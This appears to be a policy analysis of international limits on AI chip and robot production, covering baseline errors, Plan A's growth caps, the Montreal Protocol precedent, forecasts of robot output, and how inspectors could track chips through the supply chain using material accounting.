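A party might have 100 machines and an industry that makes only 20 a year, just enough to replace those that wear out. If a cap let its output double each year, it could make 40 in the first year. After 20 old machines wore out, its stock would be 120, compared with 200 under a cap that let the stock itself double. If 20 machines wore out every year, it would have 1,240 after five years under the output cap, while the stock cap would allow 3,200 (own calculations).

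A cap on output is generally looser at first if the industry had been growing faster than the cap allows, and stricter if it had been growing more slowly. Production of AI chips has been growing quickly, and production of most kinds of robot slowly. The same treaty wording could therefore be loose for chipmakers and strict for robot makers, or loose for one country and strict for another.

### Errors in the baseline

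A growth-rate cap multiplies whatever number the parties start from, including any mistake in it. Suppose a party owns 100 chips but persuades inspectors that it owns 110. Its ceiling will then always be 10% too high. One way to judge the gain is to ask how much sooner the party may reach a given size than an honest party with the same stock. For an overstatement of a fraction e, the answer in days is

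365 · ln(1 + e) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 10% overstatement this comes to about 25 days under a 4x cap and about 50 days under a 2x cap. The faster the permitted growth, the less time the lie is worth.

The excess keeps growing in absolute numbers. It starts at 10 chips and after five years reaches 320 under a 2x cap and 10,240 under a 4x cap, the latter about a hundred times the party's original stock (own calculations). A lead of 25 days matters little if the parties are worried about who is ahead in a race, but the absolute excess matters if they fear that a certain number of chips is enough to do something dangerous. Under a fixed stock cap, the excess stays at 10 chips, but the honest party can never catch up.

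A party might also understate its baseline to keep some chips hidden. If it hides 10 chips under a cap that lets its stock quadruple each year, its limit after five years will be 10,240 chips lower. Under a fixed cap, its limit would be only 10 chips lower. A generous growth-rate cap therefore discourages parties from hiding chips at the start and encourages them to overstate their baselines. Inspectors can disprove an overstatement more easily than an understatement, by asking to see the chips.

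Recurring errors are worse than a single wrong baseline. If the parties calculate each year's limit from the previous year's stock, and inspectors miss a 10% excess over the limit every year, the stock will be 61% too large after five years (own calculation). Calculating every limit from the original baseline avoids this compounding but permits the sudden sprints described above.

The date of the baseline may matter more than the accuracy of the count. At 3.3x a year, the world's stock grows by about 10% every month, so moving the date by one month changes the baseline about as much as misreporting the stock by 10% (own calculation). If governments announce in spring that they will count chips in autumn, firms will buy as many as they can before the count. Choosing a date that has already passed removes this incentive, as long as there are reliable records of the stock on that date.

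### What Plan A's rule means

Accounts of Plan A seem to contradict each other on how fast its cap would let production grow. Commentators usually quote the plan's own limit, fourfold growth a year in the production of robots and computing power. But Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describe nations "capping growth at one doubling per year". From the same starting point, five years of fourfold growth would lead to 32 times as much production as five years of doubling (own calculation).

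The 80,000 Hours transcript largely resolves the conflict. Kokotajlo says that the population of AI systems and robots would double once or twice a year. Moments later, asked why the economy grows so quickly in the scenario, he explains that governments find economic growth destabilising and hold it to about one doubling a year by capping computing power and robots. The fourfold limit therefore applies to machines, and the single doubling to the resulting economy.

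The scenario's other figures support this reading, because they are all close to one doubling a year and far from two. GDP grows at around 85% a year by 2032–33, and American output then grows at a little over 80% a year until 2039. According to a footnote quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog, world GDP rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 1.7x a year (own calculation).

Machines can multiply faster than the economy as long as they do only a small part of its work. Kokotajlo expects the whole economy to grow about as fast as the machines once the artificial workforce outnumbers the human one. The fourfold annual rate therefore seems unlikely to last through the decade. In the scenario, the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Seven more years of fourfold growth would multiply that cap by about 16,000, while American output would grow only about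 60-fold. Even if chips kept becoming more energy-efficient at the recent rate, that many would use more than twenty times as much energy as the whole world does today (own calculations).

Most likely, fourfold growth describes the early 2030s, and the limit later tightens or production falls below it. It is also not entirely clear whether the limit applies to output or to the stock, because it is described in terms of production but the figure for 2032 reads like a total. The difference hardly matters during steady fourfold growth, because three-quarters of all existing machines would be less than a year old.

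The cap is also looser than it first appears. The world's tracked stock was about 21 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To reach 5 billion by the end of 2032, it would have to grow by about 2.2x a year, well below the recent 3.3x (own calculation). The cap would therefore not slow today's chip industry, and would take effect only if AI and robots made factories multiply far faster than they do now. Kokotajlo doesn't count it among the core principles of Plan A. In the scenario, the AI Futures Project dates the American–Chinese agreement to 2029, and governments add the cap once growth alarms them.

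### MIRI's fallback

Scher and colleagues propose no numerical limit on chip production as long as inspectors can track new chips from the factory onward. If monitoring failed, their proposal would ban the production of new AI chips.

A ban would be simpler to enforce than tracking, because any new AI chip would be evidence of a violation and inspectors would not have to follow each chip to its destination. The possibility of a ban would also give chipmakers and their governments a strong commercial reason to cooperate with inspectors.

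But a ban would take years to reduce the stock. If the stock were as new as today's and chips lasted five years, more than 90% would still be running after three years. By then, algorithms that improved threefold each year would have raised the stock's effective compute about 25-fold (own calculations). Owners would also look after chips they could not replace, so many would last longer than five years. The ban would close off one source of unmonitored chips, but the parties would still depend on the draft's limits on training and research to restrict what existing chips could do.

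### The Montreal Protocol as a precedent

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how an output limit works in practice. Its main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The parties had to agree on a baseline, a unit, a formula and a timetable, as the parties to a chip treaty would.

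The Montreal Protocol used 1986 as its baseline year. Because that year had ended before the treaty was signed, no country could raise its output to gain a larger allowance. Some countries with factories under construction could add the planned output to their baseline if they finished the plants by the end of 1990. This exception suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new CFC plants. Countries with half-built chip plants would surely ask for something similar.

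To add up different chemicals, the protocol multiplies the weight of each by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-11 and CFC-12 count as 1, CFC-113 as 0.8 and CFC-115 as 0.6. Firms could switch between these chemicals, but they gained nothing by moving to a more harmful one. Different chips could be added up in the same way using H100-equivalents. Halons, fire-fighting gases that count as 3 to 10, had a separate limit, and robots might likewise have a separate limit from chips.

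The protocol limits both production and consumption, and it defines consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports

Suppose a country made 100 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986, imported 20 tonnes of CFC-11 and exported 30 tonnes of CFC-12. Its consumption, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, was 100 + (50 × 0.8) + 20 − 30, or 130 tonnes. The Montreal Protocol's original timetable froze consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989 (130 tonnes for this country), then cut it to 80% from mid-1993 (104 tonnes) and 50% from mid-1998 (65 tonnes). Production followed the same steps, with a small extra allowance, mainly so that factories could supply developing countries. Developing countries that used little could delay their cuts by ten years.

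Limiting both production and consumption would also be useful for chips, because they are mostly made and used in different places. A limit on production alone would fall largely on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, while a limit on consumption would fall on the countries that install them, above all the United States. Under the protocol's formula, a country's consumption would be the number of chips it adds to its datacentres each year, before subtracting those that wear out.

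The parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened the timetable as evidence of damage grew and substitutes improved. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production almost completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. Such changes are easier under the protocol than under most treaties. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that meets certain conditions can change the limits on chemicals already covered, and the decision binds all parties without a new round of ratification. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept being outvoted on chips, but they could agree in advance on a series of steps that take effect unless both decide otherwise.

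The same steps would do less for chips. If a treaty had taken 2025 as its baseline, it would have frozen output at about 15 million H100-equivalents a year, and the stock would settle at 74 million. Cutting output to 80% of that level would lower the stock to 59 million, and cutting it to 50% would lower the stock to 37 million, still about 1.7 times the number of chips at the end of 2025 (own calculations). Halving CFC production had a larger effect because production had been growing more slowly. A chip also becomes more useful every year as algorithms improve, whereas a tonne of CFC-12 did as much harm in 1998 as in 1986.

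The CFC industry also had an alternative to sell. DuPont, the largest producer, announced its support for international limits in 1986 and later marketed replacements. The nearest equivalent for chipmakers would be to design processors that run existing models but are poor at training new ones. But customers would have to want these processors, and because they could still run large numbers of AI workers, switching to them would do little to slow an industrial explosion.

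## How many robots a limit would allow

Plan A's scenario caps the United States at 80 million robots in 2032. Whether that is a strict limit depends on which machines count, how many already exist and how quickly factories could make more.

### Robots in use today

Published counts of robots range from thousands to tens of millions because they cover different machines. The smallest count is for general-purpose robots, which run on advanced AI models and can in principle do many kinds of task. Companies sold just over 13,000 of them in 2025, according to *Europe Is Falling Behind in General-Purpose Robotics* (Zvenyhorodskyi, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids that year. The two figures probably cover mostly the same machines.

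Industrial robots are far more common. Most are arms that stand in one place in a factory and repeat a programmed movement. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million in use worldwide in 2024. More than 2 million of those were in China, which also accounted for 54% of that year's demand, according to BISI's *Evaluating China’s AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan*. MERICS's *Embodied AI* describes how China is now building a humanoid industry on this base, though it still depends on Nvidia for chips and software. The 4.7 million and the 13,000 shouldn't be added together or compared directly, because the first is the number of robots in use and the second is one year's sales. Most industrial robots also can't switch to a different kind of work, such as building houses.

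The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of output in 2025 and of the trend since 2022. The last column shows each doubling time as a yearly growth factor (own calculations).

| Type | Made in 2025 | Output doubles every | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4x |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3x |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 1.1x |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 1.2x |
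| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 1.3x |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Humanoid output has been growing at exactly the rate that Plan A's fourfold cap would allow, but Epoch AI doesn't trust that trend. Output is still tiny, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because few can do much useful work. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable. Firms buy them for inspection and security, and Chinese manufacturers sell basic models for about $1,600, undercutting the American pioneer Boston Dynamics by more than 90%.

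### How fast output could rise without a limit

The average doubling time of three years mentioned earlier is a poor guide to what would happen if robots suddenly became good at most manual work, because demand would then be almost unlimited. To estimate the effect, Epoch AI looked at past surges in demand for complicated goods. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25x a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8x a year during it. Growth in Soviet tank output rose from 1.32x to 1.91x a year. In the cases Epoch AI considers most comparable, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Epoch AI applied these multiples to today's trends to get the doubling times given earlier, such as 10 to 16 months for established types of robot.

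The choice of cases matters a lot. Growth in American synthetic rubber output rose from almost nothing to 4.65x a year, although the industry took four years to build. Growth in output of the small piloted drones used in Ukraine rose only from 1.11x to 1.32x a year, on Epoch AI's figures. Wartime governments can also order car makers to build tanks, a power no robot company has. On the other hand, a machine that could replace most manual workers would be worth more to its buyers than any of the products in these cases.

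Epoch AI also estimated what the factories would need. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and with unlimited money a robot factory in China might take six to nine. American firms could avoid the two-year wait for a new plant by converting a car factory in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of floor space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. It would take about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

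These requirements, together with a shortage of precision parts, make the estimates lower than those based on wartime comparisons alone. Epoch AI thinks that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. It considers 5 to 10 million plausible and thinks more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These estimates assume that people run the factories and that robots don't help build them.

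Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for Forethought does include robots that build robots. They expect such an industry to double in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Their calculation from American manufacturing, described earlier, leaves out the wages of the people who now make machines, which are very roughly half the cost. Davidson and Hadshar think running around the clock would more than make up for this omission.

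They also expect growth to speed up, since products generally become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. They infer from other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. An industry that started by doubling every year would therefore reach fourfold yearly growth within about five years, and perhaps within one (own calculation). Plan A's cap would not restrict it until then, while a cap of 2x a year would do so almost from the start.

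### Is 80 million by 2032 plausible?

If the American total quadrupled every year to reach 80 million in 2032, it would be about 20,000 in 2026 and 20 million in 2031. If humanoid output has quadrupled each year, manufacturers worldwide had made about 21,000 humanoids by the end of 2025 (own calculations), so the United States would have to start with nearly all of them. Epoch AI projects about 75 million humanoids worldwide in 2031 if current trends continue, but calls this extrapolation much more speculative than those for other types of robot. Plan A's cap is therefore close to what an unreliable trend would produce if it continued for six or seven years.

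Factory space would be a bigger obstacle than raw materials. If the number of robots quadrupled each year, 60 million of the 80 million robots would be built in 2032. At 60 kg each, they would weigh about as much as 2.4 million cars, a small fraction of the world's yearly car production. But building that many humanoids in a year would take about 120 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, based on Epoch AI's figure for output per unit of factory space (own calculations). American builders would have to start building most of these plants by 2030, when there would be at most 5 million robots to help. Imports from China could fill part of the gap, but Zvenyhorodskyi warns that exporters could install kill switches in robots and shut down a customer's operations.

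Other countries would be expanding too. In the scenario, the United States gets 35% of the permitted chips and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%, according to a company column summarising the plan as it stood in October 2026 (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). If those shares applied in 2032, the world limit would be about 230 million robots. To reach it by fourfold growth, factories would have to be making about 20 million a year by the end of 2030 (own calculations). Epoch AI thinks things would have to go unusually well to reach 15 million. Zvenyhorodskyi reports that the most bullish forecast is 10 million a year within the next decade, half the number required.

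Binder is more optimistic about the years after AI can do all remote work. In his model, robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. The scenario's schedule therefore isn't absurd, but it requires such AI to arrive around the end of this decade and factories to expand with almost no delays.

The scenario also has firms that want to build more robots in 2032 than the cap allows. If the cap had quadrupled each year from the number of robots industry actually owned, those firms would need to be able to double their output in less than six months, but Davidson, Hadshar and Binder all put the initial doubling time at about a year. The simplest explanation is that the scenario's governments start with a low allowance and let it quadruple each year. The cap would then depend mostly on that starting allowance, and the growth factor would matter less than it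 appears to.

The 80 million also has to refer to fairly capable machines. If current trends continue, Epoch AI projects that there will be about 590 million wheeled robots and 310 million drones worldwide in 2031, and roughly a billion robots of all the types it extrapolates. If all of those counted, the United States would exceed its cap by owning just over 8% of them (own calculation), and households buying robot vacuum cleaners would compete with factories for room under the cap.

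### From 2032 to 2040

The table extends the American cap to 2040, when the scenario allows superintelligence. The second row assumes the number of robots grows by 80% a year, roughly as fast as American output grows from 2033 in the scenario (own calculations).

| Growth after 2032 | 2032 | 2034 | 2036 | 2038 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed cap) | 80 million | 80 million | 80 million | 80 million | 80 million |
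| 1.8x a year | 80 million | 260 million | 840 million | 2.7 billion | 8.8 billion |
| 2x a year | 80 million | 320 million | 1.3 billion | 5.1 billion | 20 billion |
| 4x a year | 80 million | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 330 billion | 5.2 trillion |

The bottom right figure, 5.2 trillion, is not realistic for human-sized robots. There would be one for every 1.7 square metres of American land. If each drew 500 watts while working and worked four-fifths of the time, they would use about 600 times as much electricity as the world generates now (own calculations). Binder thinks electricity generation would take about four years to double after human-level AI arrives, and two more years to double again. A fourfold cap would therefore stop constraining production long before 2040, because power and space would limit it first.

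Twenty billion robots, or nearly 60 for every American, would need a little over twice the world's present electricity. That is imaginable in an economy that had grown at the scenario's rate for eight years.

Judging by the scenario's figures for chips, growth does slow to roughly this rate. According to Hamamoto, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034. If the total had quadrupled in each of the previous two years, it would have been 3.75 billion in 2032, less than the American cap of 5 billion for that year. If 5 billion was 35% of the world limit, the world's chips only about doubled each year from 2032 to 2034 (own calculations). The number of robots might grow at a different rate, but if it keeps pace with either chips or output, the United States would have between 9 and 20 billion robots by 2040.

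Hamamoto puts economic growth at about 50% for 2032, which is consistent with the earlier figure of 85% by 2032–33 if growth reaches the low eighties the next year. The figures come from the AI Futures Project's economic model. Hamamoto says the project is confident that AI will transform the economy but uncertain about the numbers.

### How much work 80 million robots could do

A robot that worked 7,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, and spent the rest charging or under repair, would work 3.9 times as long as a person working full time (1,800 hours). If an hour of robot work were worth an hour of human work, 80 million robots would do the work of about 310 million people (own calculation).

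The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* puts one percentage point of American labour force participation at about 2.76 million people. At the present rate of about 62%, the workforce is roughly 170 million. The robots would add almost twice that. In full-time equivalents, they would be nearly nine times as numerous as the roughly 35 million Americans who work in production, transport, construction, repair and farming, the jobs most like those a robot would do (own calculations).

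But an hour of robot work may not be worth the same as an hour of human work. Davidson and Hadshar assume in one calculation that a robot under expert AI control is twice as productive as an average worker and works three times the hours, so 80 million robots would replace 480 million people. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical essay on growth under full automation, values a humanoid's labour at the wage of the person it replaces, which comes to about $260,000 a year for a robot that works every hour at $30. At the same wage and 7,000 hours a year each, the labour of 80 million robots would be worth $16.8 trillion a year, more than half of current American GDP (own calculation). Wages could not stay at $30 an hour if that much extra labour came onto the market within a few years, so each additional robot would be worth less than the one before.

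Robots would also need buildings and machinery to work with. American manufacturing has about $5.4 trillion of these and about 13 million workers, or some $400,000 per worker. Equipping 80 million robots to the same level would cost around $33 trillion (own calculation), more than the country produces in a year. In Binder's model, most of the cost of an automated economy is in ordinary factories, power stations and machines. Robots and chips are a small part, and even a tenfold rise in their price would barely slow growth. For some years after 2032, an extra robot might therefore be less useful than an extra factory, and a cap on robots would slow growth less than the raw labour figures imply.

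The scenario's own figures imply a much lower value per hour. According to Hamamoto, AIs and robots together do about 20% of all labour in 2032, by economic value. If about 150 million people do the other 80%, the machines' share is worth about 37 million workers. With fourfold growth from 20 to 80 million over the year, an average of about 43 million robots would be in use. Even if they did all of the machines' work and software did none, an hour of robot labour would be worth less than a quarter of a human hour (own calculations). At that rate, the full 80 million would replace about 70 million people, still twice the number in the manual jobs listed above.

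The machines' share of labour then rises to about 85% by 2035. Hamamoto gives an employment rate of 17% in 2038, which is hard to reconcile with the 8% for 2036–37 mentioned earlier. The AI Futures Project has revised the scenario several times since July, which may explain the difference.

### Factories, building sites and armies

A population of this size would matter most in robot manufacturing itself. If 1% of the 80 million robots worked in robot assembly and were as productive per hour as humans, they could staff plants that make more than 250 million humanoids a year (own calculation, using the upper end of Epoch AI's staffing estimate). The plants would still need parts and buildings, but a shortage of labour would no longer slow the industry's growth. This is the strongest reason to expect the cap to restrict production eventually, even if it doesn't at first.

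Construction would probably absorb many more. The American construction industry employs about 8 million people. On the same assumption, a tenth of the robots could do the work of 31 million people (own calculation), and they could work at night. In Binder's model, the workforce of a fast-growing automated economy is largely arms on factory floors, self-driving cranes and excavators, and manipulators on wheels. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo describes ordinary people in 2037 living in new apartment blocks that robots built within a few years.

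The military effects are harder to estimate. One per cent of 80 million is 800,000, compared with about 1.3 million people on active duty in the American armed forces. A humanoid designed to stack shelves would make a poor soldier, though it might load trucks, repair vehicles or carry ammunition. Binder is more concerned with what robots could produce. A state with automated industry would need no defence workers to build its arsenal, and a small country could field more firepower than a much larger one that still depended on people. Car makers needed months to convert their plants and retrain their staff in the Second World War, whereas robots could switch from making tractors to making shells as soon as their software and tools allowed.

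The war in Ukraine suggests that a cap on capable robots would miss part of a country's military power. Epoch AI describes how workshops there and elsewhere began without proper factories and now make more than 2 million piloted attack drones a year. These drones are cheap and do one job, so they would probably fall outside any definition of robots written for factory labour. Negotiators who care mainly about the balance of military power would want a separate limit on drones, or would have to accept that the robot cap restrains the industry that supports an army more than the army itself.

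### Doubts about the growth figures

McCluskey thinks Plan A's growth forecasts are high. He guesses that output would grow 30 to 60% a year under the restrictions he expects governments to adopt, which would probably be weaker than the plan's. Over the seven years from 2033 to 2039, growth at those rates would multiply output by 6 to 27, compared with about 60 in the scenario (own calculation). Even 30% a year is much faster than any large modern economy has sustained.

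James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute goes much further. He regards 50% growth in a single year as "science fantasy", Hamamoto reports, and says that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a country as rich as the United States. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that its researchers understand "bits" but not "atoms", and urged them to ask robot designers and construction engineers how long things take. The reader gave no estimate, but the advice is good. Epoch AI's study of factories and parts does roughly what the reader asked, and its estimate is below the scenario's schedule.

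CSET thinks it is far from clear that recent progress in AI will carry over to robots, because moving through a changing physical space takes mature software, hardware and data that don't yet exist at scale. If so, the number of humanoid robots could keep rising for years without much effect on production. Binder's argument that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery doesn't contradict this, because Binder is discussing a future AI, while CSET is discussing the robots that companies can build now.

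Economists expect far less growth than any of these researchers. In a survey of economists and AI experts quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), respondents predicted growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 even if AI advanced extremely rapidly by 2030. RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that growth would average at most 3.8 percentage points a year more with fully autonomous AI than with AI that only assists people. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, get growth of 15% a year by 2030 in their most extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. One speaker on an Epoch AI podcast predicted that economists would consider a forecast of 10% growth by 2035 insanely high and that AI researchers would consider it insanely low.

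Much of this disagreement depends on whether the workforce can be manufactured. Jones and colleagues model AI that takes over cognitive work, so their result leaves out the loop in which robots build more robots, while Binder's estimate rests almost entirely on that loop. Measurement also explains some of the gap. When machines make everything, goods become very cheap, and GDP, which adds up prices, may rise much less than the quantity of things produced. Binder avoids GDP for this reason. His measure is more relevant here because a robot cap would limit the number of machines, but his result depends on full automation, and nobody has yet automated even one complete supply chain.

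Under the slower estimates, a fixed cap would eventually restrict American firms, but a cap that quadrupled every year would not. If the world makes 7.5 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, the middle of the range Epoch AI considers plausible, and output then doubles every year, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, the world would have 230 million robots around the middle of 2035. The United States would have 80 million of them, its 35% share, so a fixed cap of 80 million would begin to restrict American firms then. A cap that started at 80 million at the end of 2032 and quadrupled every year would by then have reached about 2.6 billion (own calculations), far more than the number of robots in the world.

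## Monitoring chip production through the supply chain

To enforce a limit on AI chips, inspectors would have to know how many each plant makes and where the chips go. A United Nations advisory board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests using computing hardware for verification, either by controlling where it goes or by redesigning it so that others can monitor its use. A production limit relies mainly on controlling where chips go, which is practical only because very few factories can make AI chips.

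### From lithography machine to datacenter

An AI chip is a package of several parts. One or more logic dies, which are pieces cut from a silicon wafer, do the calculations. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data. Different companies make these parts, and a packaging plant joins them.

| Step | Who does it | Sites | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML | One main assembly site | Machines sold, moved and scrapped |
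| Logic wafers | TSMC, about 90% | Two or three plants for most AI chips | Wafers started and finished |
| Logic dies | TSMC and testing contractors | Few | Working and failed dies |
| Memory stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Few | Stacks that pass testing |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Few | Packages started, finished and failed |
| Final testing | TSMC and testing contractors | Few | Chips, by serial number |
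| Servers | Dell, Super Micro and others | Many | Chips in each server |
| Datacenters | Cloud and AI companies | Thousands | Servers installed and removed |

EUV machines print the finest circuit patterns on a wafer. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker and has sold roughly 40 to 55 a year since 2021. Each machine is as big as a bus, so a register of all of them would be easy to keep. According to the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft treaty, most AI chips are made with versions of a process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls five-nanometre.

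Wafer counts alone are a poor guide to AI chip production. Epoch AI uses TSMC's revenue and estimated wafer prices to calculate how many advanced wafers the world's plants finish each quarter. Its figures for 2025 add up to about 3.8 million (own calculation). Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used about a tenth of these. Apple alone probably used more wafers of the newest type than all four together.

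Memory and packaging plants are much better places to count AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the same four designers took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), by value, and over 90% of the main packaging capacity (87% in another of its estimates). TSMC's packaging process, called CoWoS, mounts the dies and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Industry analysts expect TSMC to have capacity for 90,000–110,000 packaging wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 65,000–75,000 a year earlier. Nearly every leading AI chip first becomes a single object at these packaging plants, and an inspector there would see few other products.

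The shortages that make these steps easy to watch also move from one step to another. Packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory has done so since, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Advanced wafers may be next, as Nvidia's Rubin chips move to TSMC's three-nanometre process. A shortage helps inspectors because anyone cheating has to take parts from a customer who will notice. Since the shortages move, inspectors should be at every step, not only the one where supply is short when the treaty is signed.

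China has a partly separate supply chain. Huawei designs AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them. IFP says this chain depends on imports of HBM and of deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which use an older kind of lithography. China also stockpiled memory in case it was cut off. Epoch AI reports an estimate that Samsung shipped about 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just as new American restrictions arrived. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 875,000 chips (own calculation). Inspectors who started work today would have to ask China to declare that stockpile, because records of future imports would not show it.

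### Matching inputs to finished chips

Material accounting compares what goes into a plant with what comes out. For logic dies at a packaging plant, the rule is

dies received = dies in finished chips + dies in recorded scrap + change in stock

If the right-hand side is too small, some dies have gone missing. The same rule applies to wafers and memory stacks.

The difficulty is that chip plants throw away a lot of what they make. Yield is the share of dies or packages that pass testing. Epoch AI's formula for the number of wafers behind a given number of chips is

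wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

where chips per wafer means the number a wafer would supply if nothing failed.

Nvidia's B200 is a useful example. Epoch AI describes it as two dies of about 800 square millimetres each with 192 gigabytes of HBM, and puts die yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. Packaging yield is somewhere between 65% and 95%. A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, has room for about 60 dies of that size. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 wafers, with a die yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 90% (own calculations):

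- 10,000 wafers × 60 dies = 600,000 dies
- 600,000 × 60% = 360,000 working dies
- 360,000 ÷ 2 = 180,000 packages started
- 180,000 × 90% = 162,000 finished chips

The records should also show 240,000 failed dies and 18,000 failed packages.

An inspector who knew only the number of wafers and the published yield ranges could conclude only that the 10,000 wafers had produced between 78,000 and 199,500 chips. Even if packaging yield were certain, a plant with a true die yield of 70% could report 60% and hide 60,000 working dies, enough for 27,000 finished chips (own calculations).

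But the plant would then have to explain its scrap, because it would claim 240,000 failed dies and have only 180,000. To pass an inspection, it would need 60,000 convincing fakes, a quarter of the pile. An inspector who could recognise a fake and tested 20 dies at random would have only about a 0.3% chance of missing them all. With 300 tests, the inspector would have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake even if fakes made up only 1% of the pile, which corresponds to about 1,080 hidden chips (own calculations). Keeping the scrap therefore improves accuracy more than a better estimate of yield would.

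A die rejected as scrap may still partly work. Manufacturers routinely sell dies with the faulty sections switched off, and even an H100 has only 132 of its 144 main processing blocks switched on. A government that wanted hidden chips might accept dies that Nvidia's customers would refuse, so inspectors would have to watch the plant destroy its scrap after the count.

Counting memory stacks provides an independent check. A B200 carries eight stacks, so the 180,000 packages in the example need 1.44 million. The 27,000 hidden chips would need another 240,000, allowing for packages that fail (own calculation). The packaging plant would have to get them from one of three companies, whose own inspectors would have counted them leaving the factory. Stacks can't be recovered from a failed package, so the plant could not hide the difference by reusing them.

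This check is especially useful against a plant that passes off AI wafers as phone wafers. If 1% of the wafers that went to other products in 2025 had secretly been made into B200 dies, they would have yielded about 550,000 chips. Counting wafers would not have revealed this, but the chips would have needed about 5% of the world's HBM that year (own calculations, using Epoch AI's prices). A designer could avoid the check by using a different kind of memory, usually with some loss of performance, so a treaty should not define AI chips by their HBM alone.

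A comparison of production with deliveries would make chips that have not yet been delivered look missing. Epoch AI assumes that packaging starts about eight weeks before a chip ships. At 2025's output of about 15 million H100-equivalents, more than 2 million would be between the start of packaging and shipment at any time (own calculation). Finished chips can also wait in storage. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, many of them apparently intended for China once exports were approved.

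Outside analysts already do a rough version of this accounting, and the errors in their estimates show why access matters. Epoch AI's figures for TSMC's three-nanometre wafers in 2025 are 4% to 13% higher, depending on the quarter, than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis. The method also has a use in US export policy. Under the recent policy on H200 exports, sellers have to show that chips for China will not reduce the capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* proposes testing this by converting chips into wafers and memory.

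### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have worked with this kind of balance for decades. At each plant that handles uranium or plutonium in bulk, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calculates the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result is almost never zero, because scales and chemical tests are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether the difference is larger than measurement error can explain. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than its records implied. Officials later attributed most of the gap to waste and radioactive decay.

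In a large plant, a small percentage error in measurement can hide a large theft. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a theft, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, the theft has to be about 3.3 times that uncertainty, or 264 kg (own calculation).

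The same arithmetic applies to chips when inspectors estimate yield instead of counting scrap. If die yield is around 60%, an error of one percentage point changes the estimated output by 1.7%, or 250,000 H100-equivalents at 2025's output. With that error, inspectors could reliably notice only a diversion of at least about 800,000 H100-equivalents (own calculations).

Chips are easier to track than plutonium because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. Nuclear inspectors likewise find it much easier to count sealed fuel rods at a reactor than to measure plutonium dissolved in acid. The chip industry's closest equivalent to a bulk measurement is public data. Epoch AI subtracts the four designers' consumption from total supply and reports the remainder as "Other", which covers untracked firms, idle capacity, stockpiles and errors in Epoch AI's estimates. For HBM, the remainder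 rose to about 38% of supply in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling. A large diversion can therefore appear even in public data, though Epoch AI warns that quarterly figures are less reliable than annual ones.

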